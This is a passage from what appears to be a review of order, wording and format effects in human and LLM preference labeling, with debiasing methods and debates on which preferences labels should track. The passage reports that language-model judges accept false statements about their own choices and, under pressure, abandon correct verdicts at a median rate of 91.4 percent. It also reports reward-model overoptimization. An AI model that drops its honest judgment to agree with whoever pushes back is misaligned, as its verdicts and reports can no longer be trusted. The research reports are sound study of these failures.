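A tie also means different things in different parts of the table. In direct choices, people could call two responses equal, but GPT-3.5 had to pick one, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed when they swapped the order of the responses. These ties, 47 percent of all pairs, therefore reflect inconsistency, probably due in many cases to position bias. Ties in the ratings arose because the scale has only seven points and GPT-3.5 gave most responses a 5 or a 6.

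The two formats are not much more consistent when ties are set aside. Where both produced a winner, the winners differed in 34 percent of the human cases and 38 percent of the model's, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. With ties included, two unrelated formats with the same shares of ties and wins would agree on 33 percent of the human comparisons and 38 percent of the model's. The actual agreement was only 8 and 4 points higher, respectively.

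GPT-3.5 produced both its ratings and its choices, but one group of people did the rating and another did the choosing. Even on the choosing task, a fourth person agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 62.7 percent of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Much of the human inconsistency would therefore have appeared without any change of format.

Similar totals also don't show that people and the model were inconsistent on the same pairs. If the two sets of inconsistent pairs were unrelated, about 34 percent of all pairs would be in both sets and 49 percent in only one. The totals are compatible with any overlap from 17 to 58 percent. To test whether a model reproduces the human effect, researchers would have to compare the direction of the change pair by pair, using people who both rate and choose.

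Bansal and colleagues also asked for 1-to-7 ratings of two responses shown together. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58 percent of 500 comparisons. Seeing the responses side by side may therefore matter as much as having to choose between them.

The answer format can also change which model appears better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. People compared the selected answers with those of a reference model. When they chose directly between answers, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When they rated answers separately, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5.0 points.

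### Newer judges and a human baseline

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of newer models using Sage, a benchmark of 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one model wrote all six, so the answers are much closer in quality. The table shows how often a verdict changed when the order of the answers was reversed, including changes to or from a tie, and how often scoring answers separately gave the same result as comparing them directly.

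| Labeler | Verdict changed with order, easy | Verdict changed with order, hard | Scores matched comparisons, easy | Scores matched comparisons, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% | 70.2% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% | 40.3% |

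Newer models still have the problem that Bansal and colleagues found. When answers were close, scores and direct comparisons agreed less than half the time. A judge can also be consistent when the order changes but inconsistent between scores and comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sensitive to order of the 13 models tested, but on the hard questions its scores matched its comparisons less often than those of the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini, which mostly favored the first response in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, changed its verdict on half of the hard pairs when the order was swapped.

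The human figures come from 20 graduate students who judged 50 of the questions given to the models. By these figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro is more consistent than people, and GPT-5-Chat is less consistent than people on hard pairs. But Feng and colleagues gave the two orders to different people, so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The 33.2 percent therefore includes ordinary disagreement between two people, whereas each model's figure compares the model with itself. One person's verdicts would probably change less often. Because the data do not show how much of the human figure is due to order, they do not establish that the best model judges have less position bias than people.

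Feng and colleagues attribute part of the models' inconsistency to situational preference, their term for a judge applying different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. This is close to a constructed preference. As evidence, they had a model write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, which reduced changes in judgment when the answers were reordered by 16 percent. Shifting criteria may explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

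### Swapped choices

The last kind of experiment shows labelers a choice they did not make and presents it as their own. Psychologists call it choice blindness when a person fails to notice such a switch. In the original 2005 study, people chose between photographs of faces. The experimenters then handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice, and most did not notice.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted this experiment to preference labeling. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, they saw the selected response alone on a new page and were asked to give a reason for choosing it. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected response instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." People pointed out only 18 of the 200 substitutions (9 percent), and 39 of the 50 missed all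 four.

The written reasons suggest that fewer people were actually persuaded. Language models sorted them by which response they described.

| What the written reason described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The substituted response | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

People clearly defended the response they had rejected in only about a fifth of the cases. In a third, their reasons still fit their original choice. Nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire at the end, so some of those who said nothing may have noticed. Many of the pairs were also hard to tell apart, and participants' choices matched the data set's existing labels only 56 percent of the time.

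Wu tested fifteen models in conversation. Each model chose between two responses to each of 200 prompts and gave a reason. The experimenter then calmly named the wrong choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A", when the model had chosen B) and asked what made that response better. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5 percent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 percent. They accepted it more often when their original choice differed from the human label, and Wu treats such disagreement as a sign of a weak preference.

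In a second version, the models first gave only a letter, with no reason. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, with the largest increase in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still corrected the experimenter almost every time, and one became harder to mislead. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by comparing the statement with their own earlier text. Another possibility is that a model treats the follow-up question as a request to argue for Response A, and complies more readily when it has not already argued for B.

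In a third version, the experimenter correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but said that the other was much better and that the model should reconsider. The 13 models with usable data gave in at a median rate of 91.4 percent.

This figure is close to the 91 percent of substitutions that people missed, but the two are hardly comparable because the people's task differed from the models' at each step.

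| Step | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| What changed after the choice | The text on the screen | The letter the experimenter attributed to the model |
| What the labeler could still see | Only the substituted response | Both responses and the model's own first answer |
| What it took to notice | Remembering which text they had preferred | Comparing the letter with the earlier answer |
| Failure without pressure | 91% of swaps missed | 0 to 33% of false statements accepted |
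| Failure under pressure | Not tested | Median of 91.4% |

People failed to notice a change at a step where they had to rely on memory. Most of the models easily detected a false statement because the evidence was still in the conversation, but they abandoned their own earlier choice, which was also visible, once someone disagreed with it. That is closer to following a majority opinion than to choice blindness. Both groups judged pairs from the same data set, but the procedures differed too much for a ratio of their effects to be meaningful.

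Neither failure changes a label already recorded, and ordinary labeling interfaces do not misreport people's choices to them. The models' failure matters more in practice, because an automated system may ask a judge to review an earlier verdict in light of a comment from a user or another model.

A fair comparison would put people in the models' position, with both responses and their own written reason still on the screen when the experimenter names the wrong response as their choice. The reverse test would show a model only the substituted response, in a new conversation, and say that the model had chosen it, so the model would have no record to check. The false labels in the experiment by Chae and colleagues come close to this test. The judges gave an average of 4.92 points when correctly told that a selection was their own and 4.91 when falsely told so.

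## Methods for removing the effects and their results in training

Some construction effects are easy to remove. A developer who doesn't want an earlier score or an author's name to influence a judge can leave it out of the prompt. Order and wording effects are harder to remove, because two responses must appear in some order and a question must have some wording. Developers therefore ask the judge the same question in several versions and combine the answers, or estimate the size of the effect and subtract it. There is reasonable evidence on how these methods change labels, but much less on whether they improve the models trained on those labels.

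### Averaging over both orders

Suppose a labeler's preference for response A over response B is d on the Bradley-Terry scale, and that first place adds b to the difference in favor of whichever response has it. Then

P(A) = σ(d + b) when A is first

P(A) = σ(d − b) when A is second

With d = 0.4 and b = 1.0, the labeler chooses A with probability 0.80 when A is first and 0.35 when A is second. Either order alone would be misleading, but the mean of the two is 0.58, close to the 0.60 expected without position bias.

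The mean is slightly too low because averaging the probabilities moves the result toward 0.50 whenever the labeler has both a preference and a position bias. *DIAL* proves this, and also proves that averaging always preserves the winner. A larger bias makes the preference look weaker, so with b = 3 the same pair averages 0.52.

Averaging the log-odds, the numbers inside σ, avoids this. Here they are 1.4 and −0.6. Their average is 0.4, which is exactly d, and half their difference is 1.0, which is b.

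Plain averaging has another small drawback for a reward model, because the averaged probabilities no longer fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Suppose A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, so A beats C by 2. With b = 1, the averaged probabilities correspond to gaps of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.67. No three scores can produce these gaps, because the first two add up to 1.60 rather than 1.67. The mismatch is minor here, and *DIAL* notes that it need not be large in general. When the bias is small, averaging mostly shrinks all the gaps by a similar proportion, which doesn't change how the responses rank.

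When a labeler is nearly certain, small changes in its probabilities can shift the log-odds average a lot. If P(A) is 0.999 in one order and 0.01 in the other, averaging the log-odds gives a label of 0.76. If the first number is 0.9999 instead, the label becomes 0.91. The plain average is about 0.50 both times. Averaging the log-odds also recovers d exactly only if position shifts them by the same amount in each order, which may not hold when the labeler is nearly certain.

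### Pairs that end as ties

Averaging over both response orders works best when the labeler gives probabilities. If it gives only a verdict, the usual rule is to keep the verdict when the same response wins in both orders and record a tie otherwise.

A judge that always picks the first response chooses A, then B after the swap, so a rule that counts conflicting choices as ties makes every pair a tie. This keeps meaningless preferences out of the data, but a data set of chosen and rejected responses can't record ties, so the pairs are lost. A developer could keep them with a soft label of 0.50, but training would then pull each pair's scores together as if the judge had found the responses equally good.

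Most judges do respond to content, and they lose only the pairs where |d| is smaller than |b|. The pair with d = 0.4 and b = 1.0 would drop out, although averaging the log-odds recovers its preference. The remaining labels come from pairs with larger differences.

Discarding every pair on which the labeler picks the same position in both orders loses information that clear pairs lack. A comparison between a good answer and gibberish trains a reward model to score gibberish low, but not to weigh completeness against brevity. During reinforcement learning, the reward model must rank responses that one language model wrote to the same prompt, and these are often close in quality. The smallest PaLM 2 labeler that Lee and colleagues tested picked the same position in both orders on 56 percent of pairs, so this rule would discard more than half of its labels. Position bias also varies by task,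 so the rule would remove more pairs from some tasks than from others.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured how the rule affects agreement with reference labels. Five judges evaluated 400 MT-Bench comparisons that have human verdicts and about 200 LLMBar comparisons in which one response is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, swap rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, swap rule |
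|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |

The rule hurt every judge on LLMBar and helped every judge on MT-Bench, though only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant. How each benchmark treats ties probably explains much of the difference. In the version of MT-Bench that *DIAL* uses, 30 percent of the human labels are ties, so a judge that produces more ties will match some of them. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, and the rule turned many correct verdicts into ties. For training, though, a discarded label is less harmful than a wrong one. A developer who drops ties needs to know how many of the remaining labels are right, and the agreement figures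 don't measure that.

A more detailed prompt can reduce the number of pairs lost to ties. Under the swap rule, 32.8 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts on MT-Bench were ties. When Soumik also asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, ties fell to 12.5 percent and agreement with people rose to 69.5 percent. The same combination cut Llama's agreement on LLMBar from 66.5 to 53.5 percent, so it is not a safe default.

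Leaving out ties can also distort how strong preferences appear. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) corrects for this in direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The corrected version won significantly more comparisons than the standard one, but the judges were Llama and Qwen models, not people.

### Estimating position bias separately

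Asking about every pair twice doubles the cost, and some existing data sets contain each pair in only one order. *DIAL* is designed for such data too. It ranks chatbots from the verdicts of many judges, and each judge has its own position term b. If s is a judge's score for a chatbot, the log-odds that the judge prefers chatbot A to chatbot B are

s(A) − s(B) + b when A's response is first

s(A) − s(B) − b when it is second

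The method can estimate b even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the log-odds that the first response wins gives

[s(A) − s(B) + b] + [s(B) − s(C) + b] + [s(C) − s(A) + b] = 3b

The scores cancel, leaving only the position bias, only if the comparisons form a loop. If a developer only compares a new chatbot with several rivals and always puts the new one first, there is no loop, and the developer cannot separate the chatbot's quality from the advantage of its position.

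After removing the position terms, *DIAL* extracts the ranking the judges share and adjusts it with a limited number of human votes. It relies more on the human votes when the judges predict them poorly.

The researchers tested this with over 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three benchmarks. They measured how well the scores predicted human votes set aside for testing, and how closely the ranking of chatbots matched the ranking from those votes. Kendall's tau measures the match between rankings, from 1 for identical to −1 for opposite. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of public votes, a competing method raised tau by 0.017 to 0.056 over human votes alone, and *DIAL* came within 0.013 of that method. The competing method used judge scores from which *DIAL* had already removed position bias, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of removing it.

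In another test, the researchers took the five judges most sensitive to order and kept a set of their verdicts that came almost entirely from one order. Pooling the verdicts without regard to order then predicted human votes much worse, while *DIAL* remained stable. *DIAL* also remained stable when the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90 percent of the time.

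The method assumes that a judge's position bias is the same for every pair of chatbots. In a simulation that broke this assumption, tau fell from 0.97 to 0.93, still above the 0.89 that 800 simulated human votes achieved alone. The simulated judges and people agreed on the underlying ranking, but real ones may differ in taste, and removing position bias does not correct for that. On non-English prompts in Chatbot Arena, the judges' overall ranking failed a statistical test of whether it fit the human votes, although a ranking based only on non-English prompts passed.

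*DIAL* also excludes ties and cases where people called both responses bad, which are 30 percent of the human labels on Chatbot Arena. It scores each chatbot as a whole, whereas a reward model needs to score individual responses. The researchers did not train a model on the corrected preferences.

Developers can instead train the judge to be less biased. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a judge that initially gave higher scores to the second response in a pair. During reinforcement learning, the share of verdicts for the first response moved toward 50 percent, but it still varied from one batch of training examples to the next until the researchers added an adjustment for position. Even a share of 50 percent doesn't rule out verdicts that change when the two responses are swapped.

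### Answering again under the opposite wording

Wording effects can't be removed with a simple swap, because a question can be rephrased in many ways. Telling models to be rational changed their decisions only modestly. More detailed personas reduced the effects of news frames but left them several times too large.

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had models consider the opposite wording explicitly. Their concern was stereotypes. A model may reject the claim that men are more rational than women but accept that women are more emotional than men. The method has four steps, each requiring a call to the model:

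1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite framing.
3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently.
4. It revises its first answer according to the guideline.

The main test used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. The chosen questions don't give enough information to tell which of two people fits a description, so the correct answer is "Unknown". A bias score measures how far the wrong answers lean toward the stereotype, and framing disparity is the difference between the scores for positively and negatively worded questions. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reduced the average bias score by 93 percent and framing disparity by 92 percent.

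The researchers also added the steps one at a time. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, ignoring the direction of the bias.

| Version | Bias score, gender | Framing disparity, gender | Framing disparity, disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.8 | 3.9 | 12.3 |
| With revision | 0.3 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| With revision and guideline | 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| With all steps | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

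Revision alone brought the overall gender bias score close to zero but increased the disparity between the two wordings. Opposite biases under them can cancel in the overall score, so a developer who checked only that score would have concluded that the problem was solved.

The measure favors the method in one respect, because a model that answered "Unknown" to everything would show no bias and no disparity on these questions. The gain was smaller on open-ended prompts about stereotypes, where the difference in the rate of harmful responses between wordings fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points for the same Llama model.

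Lim and colleagues did not test preference labels. A similar procedure might have a judge say which response is better and which is worse, then reconcile its answers. But a comparison of two poems has no correct answer to check a revision against, as BBQ questions do, so greater consistency would not show that the final verdict was closer to what people prefer.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

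To find out how much mislabeling a reward model can tolerate, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10, 20, 30 or 50 percent of 160,800 human-labeled training pairs from Anthropic. Wu then trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

The reward signal in this experiment is the average amount by which the chosen response outscores the rejected one. In Wu's fitted curves, the signal halved when 16.3 percent of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6 percent for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen response scores higher, was far less sensitive to flipped labels. The table shows the DeBERTa results.

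| Training labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the higher-scoring response changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Random flips narrow the gap between two responses' scores without changing which response is ahead, so the signal can halve while accuracy hardly falls. The preference disappears only when the flip rate reaches 50 percent.

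Accuracy also doesn't show changes that cancel each other out. With 10 percent of labels flipped, the preferred response changed on 11 percent of test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Roughly 6 percent of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5 percent from wrong to right, though some of these changes might have occurred in any retraining. Statistical comparisons with a cleanly trained model detected the damage, but a developer with only one set of labels has no such model.

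The effect of label errors depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu again flipped 30 percent of the labels, choosing either the pairs with the smallest score differences or those with the largest. Flipping the close pairs nearly eliminated the reward signal in both models, while flipping the clear pairs left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, the preferred response changed on 40 percent of test pairs when the close pairs were flipped and on 23 percent when the clear pairs were.

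Wu suggests that close pairs drive much of what a reward model learns, which is true when the labels are correct. In training, a label's effect on the scores is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model already gives that label. For a correct label, this value is 0.5 if the pair is tied but only 0.05 if the scores differ by 3. Flipping the label on the second pair would raise the value to 0.95. From the formula alone, one would therefore expect flips to do more harm on clear pairs, so the opposite result needs another explanation and preferably a replication on other data.

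To test whether the damage to the reward models affected the responses they selected, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best. The model trained on clean labels graded all the selections, including its own, which favors it, and no people judged the responses. Choosing with the clean model raised the grade by 0.335 over a random response, while choosing with the model trained on 50 percent flips raised it by almost nothing. The damaged models' own scores still rose as they had more responses to choose from, so the problem could not be detected from those scores.

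These flips were artificial, not caused by wording, order or an anchor, so the experiment gives a rough bound on the damage that a given amount of mislabeling could do. It does not measure a construction effect. In the study by Wedgwood and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored the second response by 22 points, so its verdict would follow position on at least 22 percent of pairs. If a developer showed each pair once in a random order, about half of those verdicts, or at least 11 percent of all labels, would go to the response that Claude would otherwise have rejected. That is close to Wu's 10 percent condition, but the errors would be concentrated on close pairs and so might do more harm than random flips. If the second response always came from the same model, the errors would all favor that model, and the reward model could learn to prefer its style, which it would not learn from random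 flips.

### Adding variability on purpose

An AI labeler built to simulate people may need the inconsistency that researchers try to remove from one built to produce labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, built such a simulator so that researchers could test training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65 percent of the time, about as often as another person did (66 percent), but its answers varied much less than people's. The researchers therefore created 13 simulated labelers from different models, prompts and formats, and flipped 25 percent of the labels at random.

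The added variability reproduced a problem known as overoptimization, in which a language model trained against a reward model at first improves but later produces responses that score highly without being good. With human labels, quality rose and then fell while the reward model's scores kept increasing. The varied simulated labels produced the same pattern, but labels from the single GPT-4 prompt did not. A researcher using that prompt would have trained for too long and overrated the method that selects the best of 1,024 responses. With the varied labels, the simulator ranked the training methods almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.98).

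The same variability made the labels worse for training a model directly. For the next table, people compared each model's responses with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training labels | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| 13 varied labelers with random flips | 43% |
| One GPT-4 labeler | 50% |
| People | 55% |

Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Human-like inconsistency in a labeler helps predict what will happen with human labels, but a consistent labeler produces a better model. Other qualities of the labels also matter, because human labels were much more variable than GPT-4's and still produced the best model. One possible reason is that the human labelers and the people who judged the results came from the same small group of crowdworkers, so training on human labels captured preferences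 that GPT-4's labels did not reflect, though the researchers did not test this.

The varied labelers also included models weaker than GPT-4, so the 7-point difference is not due to inconsistency alone. The inconsistency was also mostly random. Different prompts and formats may have introduced some construction effects, but overoptimization seemed to appear with random flips alone. The experiment therefore provides no evidence on whether a systematic framing or order effect would help or harm a trained model.

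### Tests on people

There seems to be no published experiment that trains one model on labels with a construction effect and another on the same labels with only that effect removed, then has people compare the two models. *BiasReducer* (2026) has a similar design, comparing language models trained with original and edited reward models. The edit reduced verbosity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) while preserving quality, but these are biases toward certain kinds of response rather than effects of how a developer asks for a judgment.

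Lee and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that strong position bias need not ruin training when the developer averages labels over both orders. They trained a summarization model on averaged labels from their smallest labeler. People preferred that model to the untreated baseline 68 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a model trained with the large labeler, which had much less position bias. The study doesn't show how much the averaging contributed, because the researchers didn't train a model without it.

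They also had the small labeler rate responses one at a time during reinforcement learning, so there was no second response to create a position effect. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the order-averaged comparisons 60 percent of the time. But this method also did not use the reward model, which can become unreliable as the language model's responses change during training, so removing position effects may have had little to do with the improvement. Bansal and colleagues' comparison of two answer formats was better controlled, since both sets of labels came from GPT-3.5 and covered the same responses. Which format did better depended on whether people evaluated the results by choosing or by rating.

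A direct test of position bias would need one labeler with a known position bias to label the same pairs in three ways: with each pair in a single random order, with both orders averaged, and with one model's responses always second. The developer would then train an otherwise identical model on each set of labels and have people compare the models' responses in random order. If position bias acts mainly as noise, the random and averaged sets should produce similar models given enough labels. The third set would show whether a reward model turns a preference for the second position into a preference for one model's writing style.

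## Whether a label without these effects is more faithful

Developers can remove some framing, order and anchoring effects from labels and reduce others, but whether this improves the labels depends on what they are supposed to match. Two developers could agree on every measurement of a labeler's framing effect and still disagree about whether removing it would make the labels better. Economists and psychologists have argued for decades over the same problem in human choices.

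### Three targets

A label could aim to match what people would say if asked in the same words, order and format. This target suits a simulator such as the one Dubois and colleagues built to predict the results of training on human labels. Another possible target is people's frame-robust preferences, the ones they state under every tested wording, order and format. A third is what people would endorse after learning the relevant facts, seeing the options described in different ways and taking time to think.

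Suppose a change of wording shifts people's answers by 25 points but does not change an AI labeler's answers. Measured against what people say, the labeler's errors under the two wordings add up to at least 25 points. The missing shift is not an error if the standard is instead frame-robust preferences, meaning those that stay the same under both wordings, because people whose answers change with the wording have no such preference on that pair.

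A label without these effects is more faithful to what people would endorse on reflection if they would reject the effects' influence on their choices. A person who learns that she favored a response only because it was on the right of the screen would probably disown the choice, but she might stand by marking an answer down because a colleague had already rejected it.

### An example with two wordings

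Suppose 80 percent of people choose response A over response B under one wording of the instruction, and 55 percent do under another. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much can be learned from two such numbers, even if each person answers only once. Their method requires that each person is randomly assigned a wording and that the wording moves people in only one direction, so that nobody would choose B under the first wording but A under the second.

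Anyone who chooses A under the wording that favors B would then choose A under both wordings, so 55 percent of people always choose A. Likewise, the 20 percent who choose B under the wording that favors A always choose B. The remaining 25 percent choose whichever option the wording favors.

| Group | Choice when the wording favors A | Choice when the wording favors B | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
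| Always choose A | A | A | 55% |
| Always choose B | B | B | 20% |
| Follow the wording | A | B | 25% |

People in the top two rows are consistent choosers. The share of them who choose A is

55 / (55 + 20) = 73 percent

Goldin and Reck assume that people who choose consistently prefer what they choose, and assume nothing about the rest. The 25 percent who follow the wording could all prefer A or all prefer B, so between 55 and 80 percent of all people prefer A.

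This calculation gives the size of each group but doesn't identify its members. Of every 80 people who choose A when the wording favors it, 55 always choose A and 25 follow the wording, but both groups give the same label. A developer could tell them apart only by asking everyone twice, but the first answer might influence the second.

The result is weaker if a wording attracts some people and puts others off. It could put off as many as 20 percent of people, in which case 35 percent would always choose A and nobody would always choose B. At least 73 percent of consistent choosers would still choose A, but the share of everyone who prefers A could be anywhere from 35 to 100 percent. Most people might therefore prefer B, even though a majority chose A under each wording.

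The next table compares four AI labelers with the original figures. The second-to-last column shows the average gap between each labeler's share of A labels and the human share under the same wording. The last column shows the average gap between the labeler's share and the 73 percent among consistent choosers.

| AI labeler | A labels when the wording favors A | A labels when the wording favors B | Distance from what people say | Distance from consistent choosers |
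|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts as people do | 80% | 55% | 0 points | 12.5 points |
| Says A 73% of the time | 73% | 73% | 12.5 points | 0 points |
| Always says A | 100% | 100% | 32.5 points | 27 points |
| Always says B | 0% | 0% | 67.5 points | 73 points |

Of these labelers, the three with no framing effect include both the best and the worst match for consistent choosers. The labeler that always chooses B contradicts nearly three quarters of these choosers, far more than a labeler with the full human framing effect does. An effect ratio of zero is therefore no evidence that a labeler reproduces people's frame-robust preferences, because the ratio is zero whichever answer the labeler consistently gives.

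### The case for removing the effects

The argument for treating construction effects as errors has three premises:

1. Some features of a question make no difference to what the person ends up with.
2. If changing such a feature changes the answer, the change does not reflect how good the options are for that person.
3. A label should reflect only how good the options are.

Almost any feature of a choice could count as part of what someone chooses, so the argument needs a way to identify the irrelevant ones. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, suggest asking whether the feature would remain if somebody else made the decision. A planner choosing a red or a green car for someone can ask which that person would choose, because each car is the same color whoever decides. The time at which the person chose is irrelevant, since it has no meaning once the planner makes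 the decision.

This test works well for position bias. A chatbot user normally sees one response, so they experience its length and tone but not its position in a pair.

Bernheim and Rangel rank A above B for a person only if that person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the wording or anchor. Otherwise they leave the pair unranked. They prove that this rule never produces a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, and that any rule that ranks more pairs must contradict some of the person's choices.

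Suppose one person would value a keyboard at $16 after a low anchor and $56 after a high one. Under this rule, the keyboard ranks above $10 and below $70, but it has no ranking against $30. A smaller anchoring effect would narrow the range of unranked amounts.

They set a choice aside only when there is reason to think the person misunderstood the options or missed relevant information. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic coming from the right. The visitors know which side British cars drive on, so stepping out reflects a lapse of attention and doesn't show what they want. By the same standard, a developer could discard a label from someone who failed a simple question about what the response contained.

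Goldin and Reck go further and try to estimate what inconsistent choosers prefer. One of their methods assumes that these people want the same things as consistent choosers with similar characteristics, such as education. Another uses a factor, such as time pressure, that changes how easily a frame influences people without changing what they want.

Some such method is necessary because people who choose inconsistently may have different preferences from the rest. In data on company pension plans, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer joining. In the example with two wordings, if 90 percent of those who follow the wording preferred A, 77.5 percent of everyone would prefer it. If only 20 percent of them did, the overall figure would be 60 percent.

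The main reply to this position is that consistent answers can also be mistaken. Goldin and Reck describe people who choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, one of which is the default. Some people ignore the default but are more impatient than they would like to be. A researcher who varied only the default would take their choices to be their real preferences.

The same problem arises with labelers who favor long responses whatever the wording. Their preference is frame-robust, but they might not endorse it on reflection. Removing framing effects can therefore bring labels closer to frame-robust preferences but no closer to what people would endorse.

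### The case against a hidden preference

Correcting a distorted preference makes sense only if the person has an undistorted one. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that people often don't. They use "preference purification" to mean treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen with better reasoning. They object that this approach models a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, without explaining psychologically how the inner agent would arrive at complete and stable preferences.

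In one of their examples, students who had received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that one already owns the mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much but, as with the keyboard prices, that does not show which figure is distorted.

Infante and colleagues' main argument is a thought experiment about Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would judge Joe's interests by what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all four but is otherwise exactly like Joe.

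SuperReasoner knows how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he still feels drawn to whichever is displayed in front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking it. His choices then depend on the display, as Joe's do. If some rule of rationality required him to rank cake and fruit anyway, he would have to invent a ranking, which would reveal nothing about what Joe wanted.

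A labeler comparing two poems about a goldfish might also have no preference between them after ideal reflection. The reflection target would then not determine which poem to label as better.

The procedure can affect answers so much that few people are consistent. One experiment that Slovic reviews used two highway safety programs, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Among people who chose between them directly, 67 percent chose the program that saved more lives. Other groups filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4 percent would choose that program.

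If nobody shifted against the overall trend, Goldin and Reck's method would classify only 37 percent of people as consistent. Of these, 89 percent favor the cheaper program, although two thirds of all people reject it in a direct choice. It is hard to see why that minority's view should count as what people in general really want.

On this view, the range of 55 to 80 percent in the earlier example is meaningless, because people who follow the wording have no preference to estimate. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that someone who holds this view need not estimate anything beyond the figure for consistent choosers.

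Infante and colleagues accept that some inconsistent choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sometimes sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can say that these customers would rather pay less without looking for an inner agent. Factual mistakes in labels, such as a wrong date, are similar.

*The econ within or the econ above* offers a broader defense. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes are coherent. According to the paper, an account based on structural rationality needs no inner agent, though it faces other challenges. One difficulty is that coherence may not be enough to identify a single answer. A person would be equally coherent valuing the mug at $7.12 in every situation or at $3.12 in every situation.

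### The case that some shifts are reasonable

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that the wording or format of a question often contains relevant information. People are more likely to call a container half empty if it used to be full, and more likely to describe a new treatment by its survival rate if it saves more patients than the old one. Someone who hears that 90 percent of patients survive can therefore reasonably infer that the treatment is better than usual. Experiments have found that listeners make such inferences, and that the framing effect weakens when they are prevented from doing so.

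McKenzie and colleagues propose that a change in a person's answer should match the change in what that person has reason to believe, rather than requiring the same answer under every wording.

They illustrate this with an experiment in which students set salaries for two programmers. One had better grades but had written 10 programs in an invented programming language, while the other had written 70. Students who saw one candidate each gave the higher salary to the programmer with better grades, but students who saw both gave it to the more experienced one. A student who saw only one candidate could not know whether 10 programs was a lot. When the researchers gave students' guesses about the usual range of experience to other students, who each evaluated one candidate, the guesses alone reproduced the reversal.

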